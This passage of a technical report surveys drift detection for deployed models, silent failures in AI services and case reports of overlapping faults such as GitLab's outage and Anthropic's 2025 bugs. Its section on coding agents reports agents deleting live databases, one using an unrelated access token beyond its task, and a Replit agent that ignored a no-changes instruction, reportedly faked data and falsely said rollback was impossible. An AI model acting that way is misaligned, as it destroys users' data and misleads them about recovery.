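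*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), a larger comparison, tested ten detectors on 16 artificial and real streams, using nine configurations of the model whose errors the detectors monitored. No detector was best overall. ADWIN found changes most often but was more prone to false alarms, while Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but responded slowly. Detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden changes.

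DDM therefore appears to raise alarms too readily in Oda's results but sparingly in those of Iovine and colleagues. The difference may come from the model being monitored. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 cases with one type of model and about every 1,400 with another. On the same stream, ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM missed between 20% and 80% of the changes, depending on the detector and the model. A company can't assume that a published false-alarm rate or detection delay will hold for its own system.

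Published delays also tend to understate detection latency. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) averages the detection time over detected changes only, as is common, so missed changes do not lengthen the average. Suppose a detector catches 40% of drifts after ten days, and a yearly review finds the rest after six months on average. The benchmark's delay would be ten days, but the mean detection latency would be nearly four months, which is the figure needed to estimate the risk of a double fault.

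### Waiting for the right answers

These experiments mostly assume that the right answer arrives as soon as the model makes a prediction. In practice, a hospital waits for laboratory results and a lender may learn of a default months after granting the loan, just as the bank waits for disputes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that detectors such as DDM and ADWIN can use only cases whose outcomes are known.

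Oda measured the effect of label delay and found that it simply adds to the detection latency. With immediate labels, the two-part monitor detected a change of rule after 1,300 cases. When labels were delayed by 1,000 cases, detection took 2,300 cases, and when they were delayed by 2,000, it took 3,300.

If disputes take 30 days to reach the bank, detecting a jump from 5% to 7% takes 43 to 61 days instead of 13 to 31. In the earlier example, where the fallback breaks once a year on average and repair takes one day, the chance of a double fault would then be about 11% to 16%. Even a perfect detector could not reduce it below 8%, because of the label delay and the repair time.

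Late labels also make repair harder. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the label delay with the time a gradual drift takes to complete. If the delay is twice as long as the drift, the pattern that produced a case before the drift has disappeared by the time its label arrives. Engineers who retrain on such labels may teach the model a pattern that no longer holds.

Some labels never arrive. When a bank blocks a payment, it may not find out whether the payment was legitimate, and a lender doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have repaid. Late labels only make measured accuracy out of date, but when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed, the measurement is biased and waiting longer does not correct it. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases regardless of what the model decided.

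### Watching the inputs instead

Because labels arrive late, many teams monitor a model's inputs, which are available at once. In Oda's experiments, label delay had no effect on how quickly the monitor detected a change in inputs. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. They also distinguish two possible causes that need different repairs: a change in the population, or a fault in the data pipeline that feeds the model wrong values.

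An experiment with chest X-rays shows how easily harmless changes can set off an alarm. For *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered images in 30 controlled ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and gave them to two publicly available classifiers. Each test compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. A monitor of the classifier's internal representation, the numbers it computes just before its final outputs, raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, while a monitor of the outputs did so in 52%.

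The team then changed the internal representation only in directions that do not affect the final layer's output. The classifiers' outputs stayed the same to at least twelve decimal places, so the change could not have harmed anyone. The internal monitor still raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. Both classifiers were less accurate than the team had required in advance, which limits what the experiment can show about clinical use. However, two better-performing networks of different designs gave the same result in the harmless test.

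These findings fit older evidence from Rabanser and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that the power of such tests depends on the kind of shift and on how the monitor represents the data. Badea and colleagues also cite a study of real chest X-rays by Kore and colleagues, in which input monitors detected changes while the model's overall performance stayed the same.

Monitoring hospital records over a rolling window adds a delay. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* uses a 14-day window, chosen partly because patients stayed just under two weeks on average and partly to gather enough cases while remaining responsive. For the first week after a change, most cases in the window are from before it.

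A fall in performance while the inputs look normal is more dangerous for recovery than a change in the inputs that leaves performance intact. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulation from a survey of mental health in the technology industry. Their classifier predicts whether someone has sought treatment, relying heavily on how much the person's condition interferes with work. Over 20 steps, they weakened the link between interference and treatment by up to half without changing the distribution of the inputs. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and three types of input monitor gave no reliable warning.

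Lafrance and colleagues designed the drift to leave the inputs unchanged, so the input monitors could not have detected it. The simulation shows that such a failure can happen, but not how common it is. The fraud example from the beginning is less extreme because a switch to many small purchases might show up in the inputs, though the bank would still have to work out that the purchases were fraudulent.

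Lafrance and colleagues also tested a monitor that uses labels and raises an alarm when precision drops by more than five percentage points. At 300 cases a day, each step of the drift lasted about 1.7 days.

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | step 6, about day 10 |
| One week | step 10, about day 17 |
| One month | none within the 20 steps |
| One year | none within the 20 steps |

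The last two rows have no alarms partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks. With a delay of one month, the same alarm would have arrived around day 40. Even the immediate alarm stopped for the next three steps because precision happened to recover, which is unsurprising with only 500 cases per step.

An unnecessary alarm can waste labels as well as time. When only the inputs had changed in Oda's experiment, retraining used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. After the rule changed in the STAGGER streams, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor designed to ignore harmless shifts. Its mathematical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about how the data changes, which the operator cannot readily check without labels.

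### Silent changes in served models

Many companies use a language model run by another firm through an application programming interface (API). The provider can change the model or the software around it without telling them. Such a change can be much easier to detect than gradual drift, because the customer chooses the test questions and can ask them at any time. In terms of Lorden's formula, the customer can look for questions with a large divergence instead of waiting for cases to arrive.

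*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for detecting changes in a model. The test sends the single letter "x" and requests one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the log probabilities, which are the model's scores for the most likely tokens. These scores vary slightly even between identical requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. On altered copies of five open models, it could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions.

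They monitored 189 API endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for periods within a span of more than four months. They compared each day's hourly results with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. This is close to the once-a-year rate invented for the fallback example, although a change in a model is not necessarily a fault. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but would not give details, and two others did not reply. Without a record of what changed, the researchers could not count false alarms or missed changes. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large API gateway, returned the scores the method needs.

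A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses only the model's replies. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie and sharply alter the mix of replies. The researchers sampled 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days, so confirming a change took longer than the one-day sampling interval.

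Both tests show that a model has changed, but neither shows whether its answers have become worse. They would also miss drift like the bank's, where the model stays the same. Detecting that requires grading the answers, which companies often do with another language model, known as a judge. If the judge runs behind an API, it can also change without notice, so a fall in the scores may come from the judge rather than the product.

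*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) deals with this by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. If the judge's grades on these answers change, the judge itself must have changed. The method detected a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

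By contrast, the common practice of rerunning an ordinary significance test after every new result raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Each repetition of a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm adds another chance of one. A Page–Hinkley detector that Li calibrated to avoid this problem detected the change of Gemini version only 8% of the time.

Li also found that averaging across topics can hide a fault. When quality fell slightly in only one topic, monitoring the overall scores never detected the drop, even when the judge graded 30% of the answers. Monitoring each topic separately detected it with the same amount of grading.

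## Records of deployed AI systems: how long failures go unnoticed

Even a good statistical test can need days or weeks to detect a small drop in accuracy. Many failures in deployed systems, such as a scheduled job that never runs, should be much easier to spot, but they can also last for weeks because nobody checks where they would show up. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded how long such failures lasted or who noticed them, but each study's results depend partly on how its cases were selected.

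### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record of a personal assistant that runs on large language models. The assistant answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user daily digests. Wu built it and operates it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It began running in early March 2026.

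In 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June, something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. This happened despite extensive checks, which by the end of the study included 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of the code) and a daily audit with another 827 checks.

Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, although one outage in the same set lasted only nine hours. The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more time there is for a second one. If a fallback breaks once a year on average, it has about a 0.15% chance of breaking within 13 hours and about a 15% chance within 60 days.

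In the 13-hour case, the assistant accidentally stopped all its replies to the user by saving notes in a file that also controlled how it replied to messages. People tend to notice a total loss of service fairly quickly. The failures that lasted for weeks were in places that no test covered, such as the operating system's permissions or the monitoring itself.

About 70% of the failures came to light because a person noticed something wrong with the system's output, such as a thin digest or a missing report. Unit tests found almost none, but this is because Wu chose only silent failures, and a fault that a test catches never becomes silent. A more informative review of the first 15 incidents found that the audit, as it stood before each one, could have given partial warning of two and fully prevented none. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system.

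Wu also estimates that silent failures took ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair. If so, faster repair would hardly shorten the window of vulnerability, as with Baker and colleagues' disks. But the estimate is a judgement from experience, and the longest incident doesn't fit it very well.

### How an error message became news

Four of the incidents involved a failure that Wu calls "fail-plausible", in which a model receives an error message in place of information and turns that message into believable false content.

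One of these began with a malformed character in text that the system had collected for a nightly summary. The character caused a request to the model to return an error. The program wrote the error message to the same output stream as its results, so the system saved the message as a summary of the user's notes. Another model call was supposed to look for themes across these summaries. It received error messages and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to the company that hosts many open AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

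The most important repair was a small one, in which Wu redirected error messages to a separate stream so that they could no longer mix with the data.

A fallback can have the same effect without a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a simple script sent some leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had worked. The result looked plausible enough that a casual reader could miss the failure for weeks.

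This form of masking is especially awkward because reading the output was the most effective way to find failures in this system. Someone would probably have questioned an empty digest on the first day.

### A failed backup and 67 empty checks

In the 60-day failure, backups to an external disk failed with a permission error because macOS did not allow scheduled programs to access the disk. Over several weeks, the operators tested six explanations, including the disk's format and the ownership of its files, but all were wrong.

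macOS was also blocking the operators' diagnostic tools. A blocked tool returned nothing, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. The operators found the real cause only when they looked in the macOS log. The tools now record a refusal of access separately from an empty result.

Wu calls this the longest silence in the study, but the operators spent weeks investigating, so they must have known for part of the time that something was wrong. Those weeks count as repair time, so the 60 days are better understood as the whole window of vulnerability. It's unclear how much of that window was detection latency. If the computer's main disk had failed during it, any data without another up-to-date copy would have been lost for good.

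In the other case, the program that ran the audit's checks looked for their code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran empty code, which cannot fail, and reported a pass. Wu says this went on for months, though given the system's age, it can't have been much more than three months.

The 67 checks were about 8% of the total at the end of the study. The audit ran every day but was no use for detecting the faults these checks covered. In Baker and colleagues' formula, the detection latency for such a fault therefore has no upper limit unless something else reveals it.

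Wu found the problem through sabotage validation, which means deliberately breaking whatever a new check is meant to protect and seeing whether the check fails. One new check passed when it should have failed, which led Wu to the other 67. The Alto 2's broken error detection went unnoticed for about two years, and a test like this might have exposed it much sooner.

These figures may not generalise. They come from one system with an unusually attentive operator, and Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves. The study also omits any fault that was still hidden in June. Because the system was only three months old, no failure could have gone unnoticed for much longer than that. Sixty days is therefore a poor guide to the longest time a failure might go unnoticed in an older system.

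### Public incidents

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected a broader but less detailed sample of 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. Nineteen (53%) were silent, meaning no alert went off and someone discovered the failure through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. The dataset also contains 14 incidents that Bajaj constructed from anonymised company experience. The 53% rightly excludes these because they can't show how often anything happens.

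Some of the public cases are not really failures of deployed AI. Bajaj's sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the UK Post Office accounting system whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local post offices. Horizon shows how much harm an undetected failure can do, but it is conventional software from 1999. In another case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. Nobody was operating a monitored system, and the delay was the time until someone looked up the citations. Leaving out Horizon alone would hardly change the result. If Bajaj counted it as silent, the figure would become 18 of 35, or 51%.

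The detection times are harder to trust. Bajaj reports an overall median of 72 hours but defines silent failures as ones that people discover weeks to months later. If 53% of the incidents were silent by that definition, the median would have to be weeks or longer. The 53% therefore makes more sense as a measure of how people found the failures than of how long it took.

Another problem is that the median times may include constructed cases as well as real ones. The severity percentages are supposed to cover only real cases, but for three of the six classes of failure they add up only if constructed cases are included. In the two classes with no constructed cases, the median detection time was 72 hours for 13 safety and compliance failures and 720 hours (30 days) for five evaluation failures, in which the measurements themselves were faulty. Five cases is very few, but one would expect failures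 of this kind to take longer to detect.

Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. An independent engineer classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj every time, but did not check whether they were silent. Cases that reach a court or a regulator usually involve serious harm, so the sample can't give the rate for ordinary failures.

### Loud and silent failures in gateways

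Many companies send their requests to AI providers through a gateway, a program that chooses a provider and can switch to another if the first fails. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures of such gateways. Three produced errors or crashes that standard monitoring picks up. The other two were silent, with every request coming back marked as successful.

One of the silent faults was in the fallback itself. Pandey and Singh built a test system that kept conversations in a shared store so that a second provider could continue them if the first failed. With five conversations at once, this worked almost perfectly. With 100, simultaneous updates overwrote one another, the second provider received fragments of the wrong conversations, and about 28% of conversations survived the switch intact. The researchers noticed only because they were measuring whether the conversations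 stayed coherent. A company that tested this fallback with only a few users would have missed the fault.

One of the loud failures built up unnoticed at first. In LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, a counter of requests in progress went up when a request started but did not always come down if the provider failed. Each such error used up a little of the limit on simultaneous requests, until the gateway refused all new requests for a customer's access key even though none were in progress. Pandey and Singh class this failure as loud because the refusals were obvious.

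We can't estimate how common silent failures are or how long they last from five cases without durations. Three of the five came from public bug reports, where Pandey and Singh expect silent failures to be under-represented because engineers mostly report failures that their monitoring detects.

### Larger records from Microsoft

Two studies of Microsoft's cloud services cover many more incidents, though they include obvious failures as well. One, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The monitors for AI services also had a higher false alarm rate (11.0% against 3.8%).

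The gap may have narrowed since, because these services were new and almost half were still in development or preview. But one cause seems likely to last. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the request completed normally but the output was wrong or inappropriate. Monitoring for errors and delays doesn't detect such failures, so users often had to report them.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025. Automatic monitoring caught about 74% of them before a customer reported them. This higher figure is unsurprising because about three quarters of the incidents produced a standard server error.

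| Study | Incidents | Share that people found |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | 22 silent incidents in one assistant | about 70%, by reading the output |
| Bajaj | 36 public incidents | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Generative AI incidents at Microsoft, 2020–2024 | 38% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 serious incidents at Microsoft, 2025 | about 26% |

The shares differ largely because the studies started from different sets of incidents. Wu counted only failures that had got past the automatic checks. The Microsoft researchers took their incidents from an incident-ticket system, which doesn't include failures that nobody noticed.

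Neither Microsoft study gives detection times, but the second, by Ranganathan and colleagues, allows a rough upper limit. It measures the time from the start of a failure until engineers have brought it under control, which includes detection. Three quarters of the incidents were under control within about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May, so detection took no longer than that in those cases. These limits are far shorter than the longest times that failures went unnoticed in Wu's study, but they apply to serious failures that were mostly easy for software to detect.

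### Hospitals and medical devices

How long a failure lasts in a hospital can depend on how often someone checks. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 algorithms that process medical scans at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Two of the algorithms stopped receiving images, one because the description attached to a type of scan had changed, and the other after changes to technical systems. The team noticed when the weekly number of runs fell to zero.

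A weekly count should reveal a complete stop within two weeks. But the clinic had used its first algorithm since 2019 and began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024, so a similar stop in the early years might have lasted longer. The clinic had a fallback in both cases. Support staff ran the first algorithm on request until the team corrected the routing, and another model was already available to replace the second.

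A count of runs can't reveal that an algorithm is marking the wrong part of an image, so the clinic depends on staff to report such failures. Radiology departments often rely on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026).

Some hospitals have had much less monitoring. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) quotes a medical informatics chief who recalled that nobody was monitoring anything about five years earlier, and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year. By the rule for disk audits, a yearly check that catches every fault gives a mean detection latency of six months. A review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reports that only 58.1% of a national sample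 of US hospitals did any monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous drift detection.

Records of medical device recalls cover many more products but don't measure detection latency. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Recalls affected 43 of them, a median of 458 days after authorisation. That interval doesn't show how long a fault went unnoticed, because the fault could have been present from the first day or introduced by an update shortly before the recall.

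Recalls suggest that repair can also be slow. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls of AI devices. At the end of the study, 108 were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't prove that the fault remains. But a manufacturer may have to correct thousands of devices in different hospitals, whereas Wu could often repair the assistant by changing a line of code. Wu's estimate that detection takes far longer than repair may therefore not hold for medical devices.

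### Second failures in the records

None of these datasets has a field for a second failure that occurs while the first is still unnoticed, and the way researchers classify incidents can remove evidence of one. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues kept only the one that came first in the summary. Chen and colleagues chose the most prominent category, and Bajaj gives each incident a single class. The lack of double faults in their tables therefore doesn't show that double faults are rare.

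Wu's written accounts describe overlapping failures. On two consecutive days, the evening digest failed because the system had stopped using its main model provider after errors, and daytime jobs had used up the fallback provider's free quota. The alert showed only "bad gateway" because each program that passed the error along had dropped part of the explanation.

In the nine-hour outage, the program that handles the assistant's messages stopped and three safeguards failed. A night-time filter silenced the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. Another program logged the problem but sent no alert, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the restart had worked. At least some of these defects had probably been there since the safeguards were set up, but they did no harm until there was an outage to report. In both cases, the overlap made the failure longer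 or harder to diagnose, but the service recovered.

The backup failure must have overlapped with other incidents too. Given the age of the system, the 60 days of the failure must include at least three of the eight weeks that the study covers, and 21 other incidents came to light in those eight weeks. None of those that Wu describes destroyed the data that the backup was supposed to protect. The assistant therefore seems to have had several faults at once while its backup was not working, but not the combination that would have made the data unrecoverable.

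## Case reports: what happened when faults overlapped

Unlike Wu, some operators have lost live data and then found their backups missing. Others have had several faults degrade a model at once. Some have published detailed accounts, so we can ask which fault came first, whether the second was independent of it, and what was left to recover from.

### GitLab's missing backups

The most complete example comes from ordinary software, at GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. On 31 January 2017, an engineer accidentally deleted part of GitLab's live database, and colleagues looking for the latest daily backup found that there wasn't one.

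GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the backups failed unnoticed. The server running the backup program used version 9.2 of the database software by default, but the database used version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error. Each error triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked a required signature. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

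GitLab doesn't say how long the backups had been failing, but it was probably at least as long as GitLab normally kept them. Its system deleted old backups automatically after a while, and the storage was empty when the engineers looked.

Two other kinds of copy existed. A secondary server copied each change from the primary one so that it could take over, and a daily snapshot supplied the staging system, where engineers try out changes. The evening then went as follows:

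| Time (UTC) | Event | Usable copies of the database |
|---|---|---|
| 17:20 | An engineer takes an extra snapshot to test a planned change | primary, secondary, two snapshots |
| About 23:00 | Under heavy load, the secondary falls too far behind to catch up, and an engineer wipes it to start again | primary, two snapshots |
| About 23:30 | An engineer tries to clear the secondary once more but runs the command on the primary, and about 300 GB disappears within seconds | two snapshots |

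GitLab restored the 17:20 snapshot, which took until the following evening because the staging system had slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code was stored separately and survived, so staff used it to rebuild the lost projects in a basic form.

The broken backups were unrelated to the heavy load. The last two faults were linked, though, since the engineer was deleting files only because the secondary needed rebuilding. The repair also exposed another latent fault. Almost a year earlier, someone had set the maximum number of connections far too high, and the database had run normally ever since. When the engineers restarted it that night, it would not start until they lowered the setting.

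An earlier alarm about the backups might not have saved the data. A working daily backup could have been up to 24 hours old, while the snapshot happened to be only six hours old. GitLab blames the missing backups for the slow restoration rather than for the lost data. But their absence left the company dependent on luck, because without the engineer's extra snapshot, the newest copy would have been almost a day old.

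### Coding agents that deleted data

A coding agent uses a language model to write and run commands for a user. Several agents have deleted live databases since 2025, and early reports often described the data as permanently lost.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was working in the company's staging environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed its user to delete anything in the account.

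Railway, the hosting company, kept backups of the live database on the same volume as the database itself, so a single command deleted both. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

Unlike in GitLab's case, no backup had stopped working beforehand. The latent fault was where the backups were stored, and an audit comparing the copies with one another would have found them all intact. Faster detection would not have helped much either. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but at that time a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately. The same action in the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

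Crane restored the old backup and spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, which quoted Crane's confirmation dated 27 April. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the company keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

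*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a failure at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. Grigorev ran the organisation's course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and relies on a "state file" listing what already exists. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When the agent Claude Code ran Terraform, the tool had no record of the existing servers and started to create duplicates.

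Grigorev noticed and stopped it. He told the agent to remove the duplicates, then copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command. This deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots.

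As at GitLab, the destructive mistake came during the repair of a smaller one. Both projects also shared a Terraform setup because Grigorev wanted to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate.

Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the recovery. Grigorev says everything came back, but if the snapshot was the one made at 2 a.m., it would have missed anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. Grigorev has since set up a daily job that restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it, so a broken backup should go unnoticed for about a day at most.

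In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, who had told it not to change anything without permission. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said that it also faked data. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back. His posts, which LatestLY reproduced, show that the rollback worked, and Fortune (2025) also reported that he recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up, or overwritten the copy that could still be restored.

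| Case | Fallback that seemed lost | Did the deletion also remove it? | What restored the data | Data still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 | Daily backups | No, they had already stopped working | A snapshot from six hours earlier | About six hours of changes |
| Replit, 2025 | Rollback | No, it still worked | The rollback | None known |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Automatic snapshots | Yes | A snapshot visible only to Amazon | None known |
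| PocketOS, 2026 | Backups on the same volume | Yes | Recovery by Railway | None known |

Only GitLab had a fallback that broke on its own and stayed broken until someone needed it. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, one command removed the data and the backups together. The formula for two independent copies doesn't apply to this kind of common-cause failure, because no time passes between the two losses.

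Two later cases may have ended worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of editing work. If that is right, there can't have been a complete, usable backup. The case would match GitLab's only if a backup had existed and failed unnoticed.

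### Why these cases don't give a rate

Unrecoverable losses are hard to count from public records. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. In that database, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss" in Lemkin's case, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* (2026) records "significant data loss". Lemkin's and PocketOS's databases were both recovered, but news coverage is heaviest in the first day or two, when the outcome is still unknown.

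Other losses never reach a public record. A small firm that loses its data may prefer to keep quiet, and GitLab was unusual in streaming its recovery live on YouTube. A company that finds a broken backup in a routine test and repairs it before a second fault occurs doesn't make the news either. We would need to know how often companies do this to estimate the chance that a broken backup ends in a loss.

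We would also need to know how many agents have permission to delete live data, and how many commands they run. Without those figures, we can't tell from four well-known deletions whether such accidents are rare or common. The recoveries may not be typical either, because Crane appealed publicly to Railway's chief executive and Grigorev paid for a higher level of support to get a faster reply.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

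Faults can also combine to cause problems other than data loss. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes in detail three separate bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September, reaching all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
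| A wrong setting produced stray characters and errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug upset the choice of the next token | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it shared work among its servers. This routine change unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

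This twentyfold increase made the problem much easier to notice. The number of graded answers needed to detect a fault grows roughly with the inverse square of the rise in errors, so a fault in 0.8% of requests takes about 400 times as many answers to detect as the same fault in 16%. Individual users may have noticed sooner, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

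Users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The detection latency was about three weeks, measured to the start of the investigation. The first fix for the routing fault came 30 days after the fault began.

By the time the investigation was under way, the system had three faults. They produced different symptoms on different hardware, and all three may have affected Sonnet 4 at once. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Anthropic's description of the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn’t point to any single cause". Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with a seemingly routine change made that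 day.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Anthropic learned the extent of the problems gradually. On 9 September, the company announced that it had resolved two bugs and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3. Engineers had rolled back the faulty code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, so Opus 3 users probably had the same bug for eight days longer.

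Two obstacles besides the overlap contributed to the delay. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Either obstacle would have slowed the search even if there had been only one bug.

### The bug behind the workaround

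The compiler bug has a longer history. A language model produces text one token at a time by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was set to zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. Its engineers added a workaround.

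They later traced the problem to a precision mismatch. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and that token could disappear from the list.

On 26 August 2025, Anthropic introduced a rewrite that fixed this mismatch. Since the cause seemed to be fixed, the engineers also removed the workaround. But without anyone knowing, the workaround had been hiding a second, deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some combinations of model settings and batch size (how many requests the chip handles together), the method returned completely wrong results.

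According to Anthropic's account, removing the workaround exposed the bug, which the workaround could have concealed for about eight months. The bug was harmless for most of that time, so the detection latency starts only when the workaround was removed. For Haiku 3.5, Anthropic detected the problem and rolled the code back within nine days.

The case illustrates why Saltzer and Kaashoek want systems to report the errors they mask. A record of how often and in what circumstances the workaround changed the result might have shown that the precision mismatch didn't explain every case. The bug was also hard to study once it was active, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

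### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models.

The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses were making the program appear frozen. It announced the change inside the product, and users could reverse it, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April after complaints. The software did what its designers intended, so whether this was a fault depends on what users were entitled to expect.

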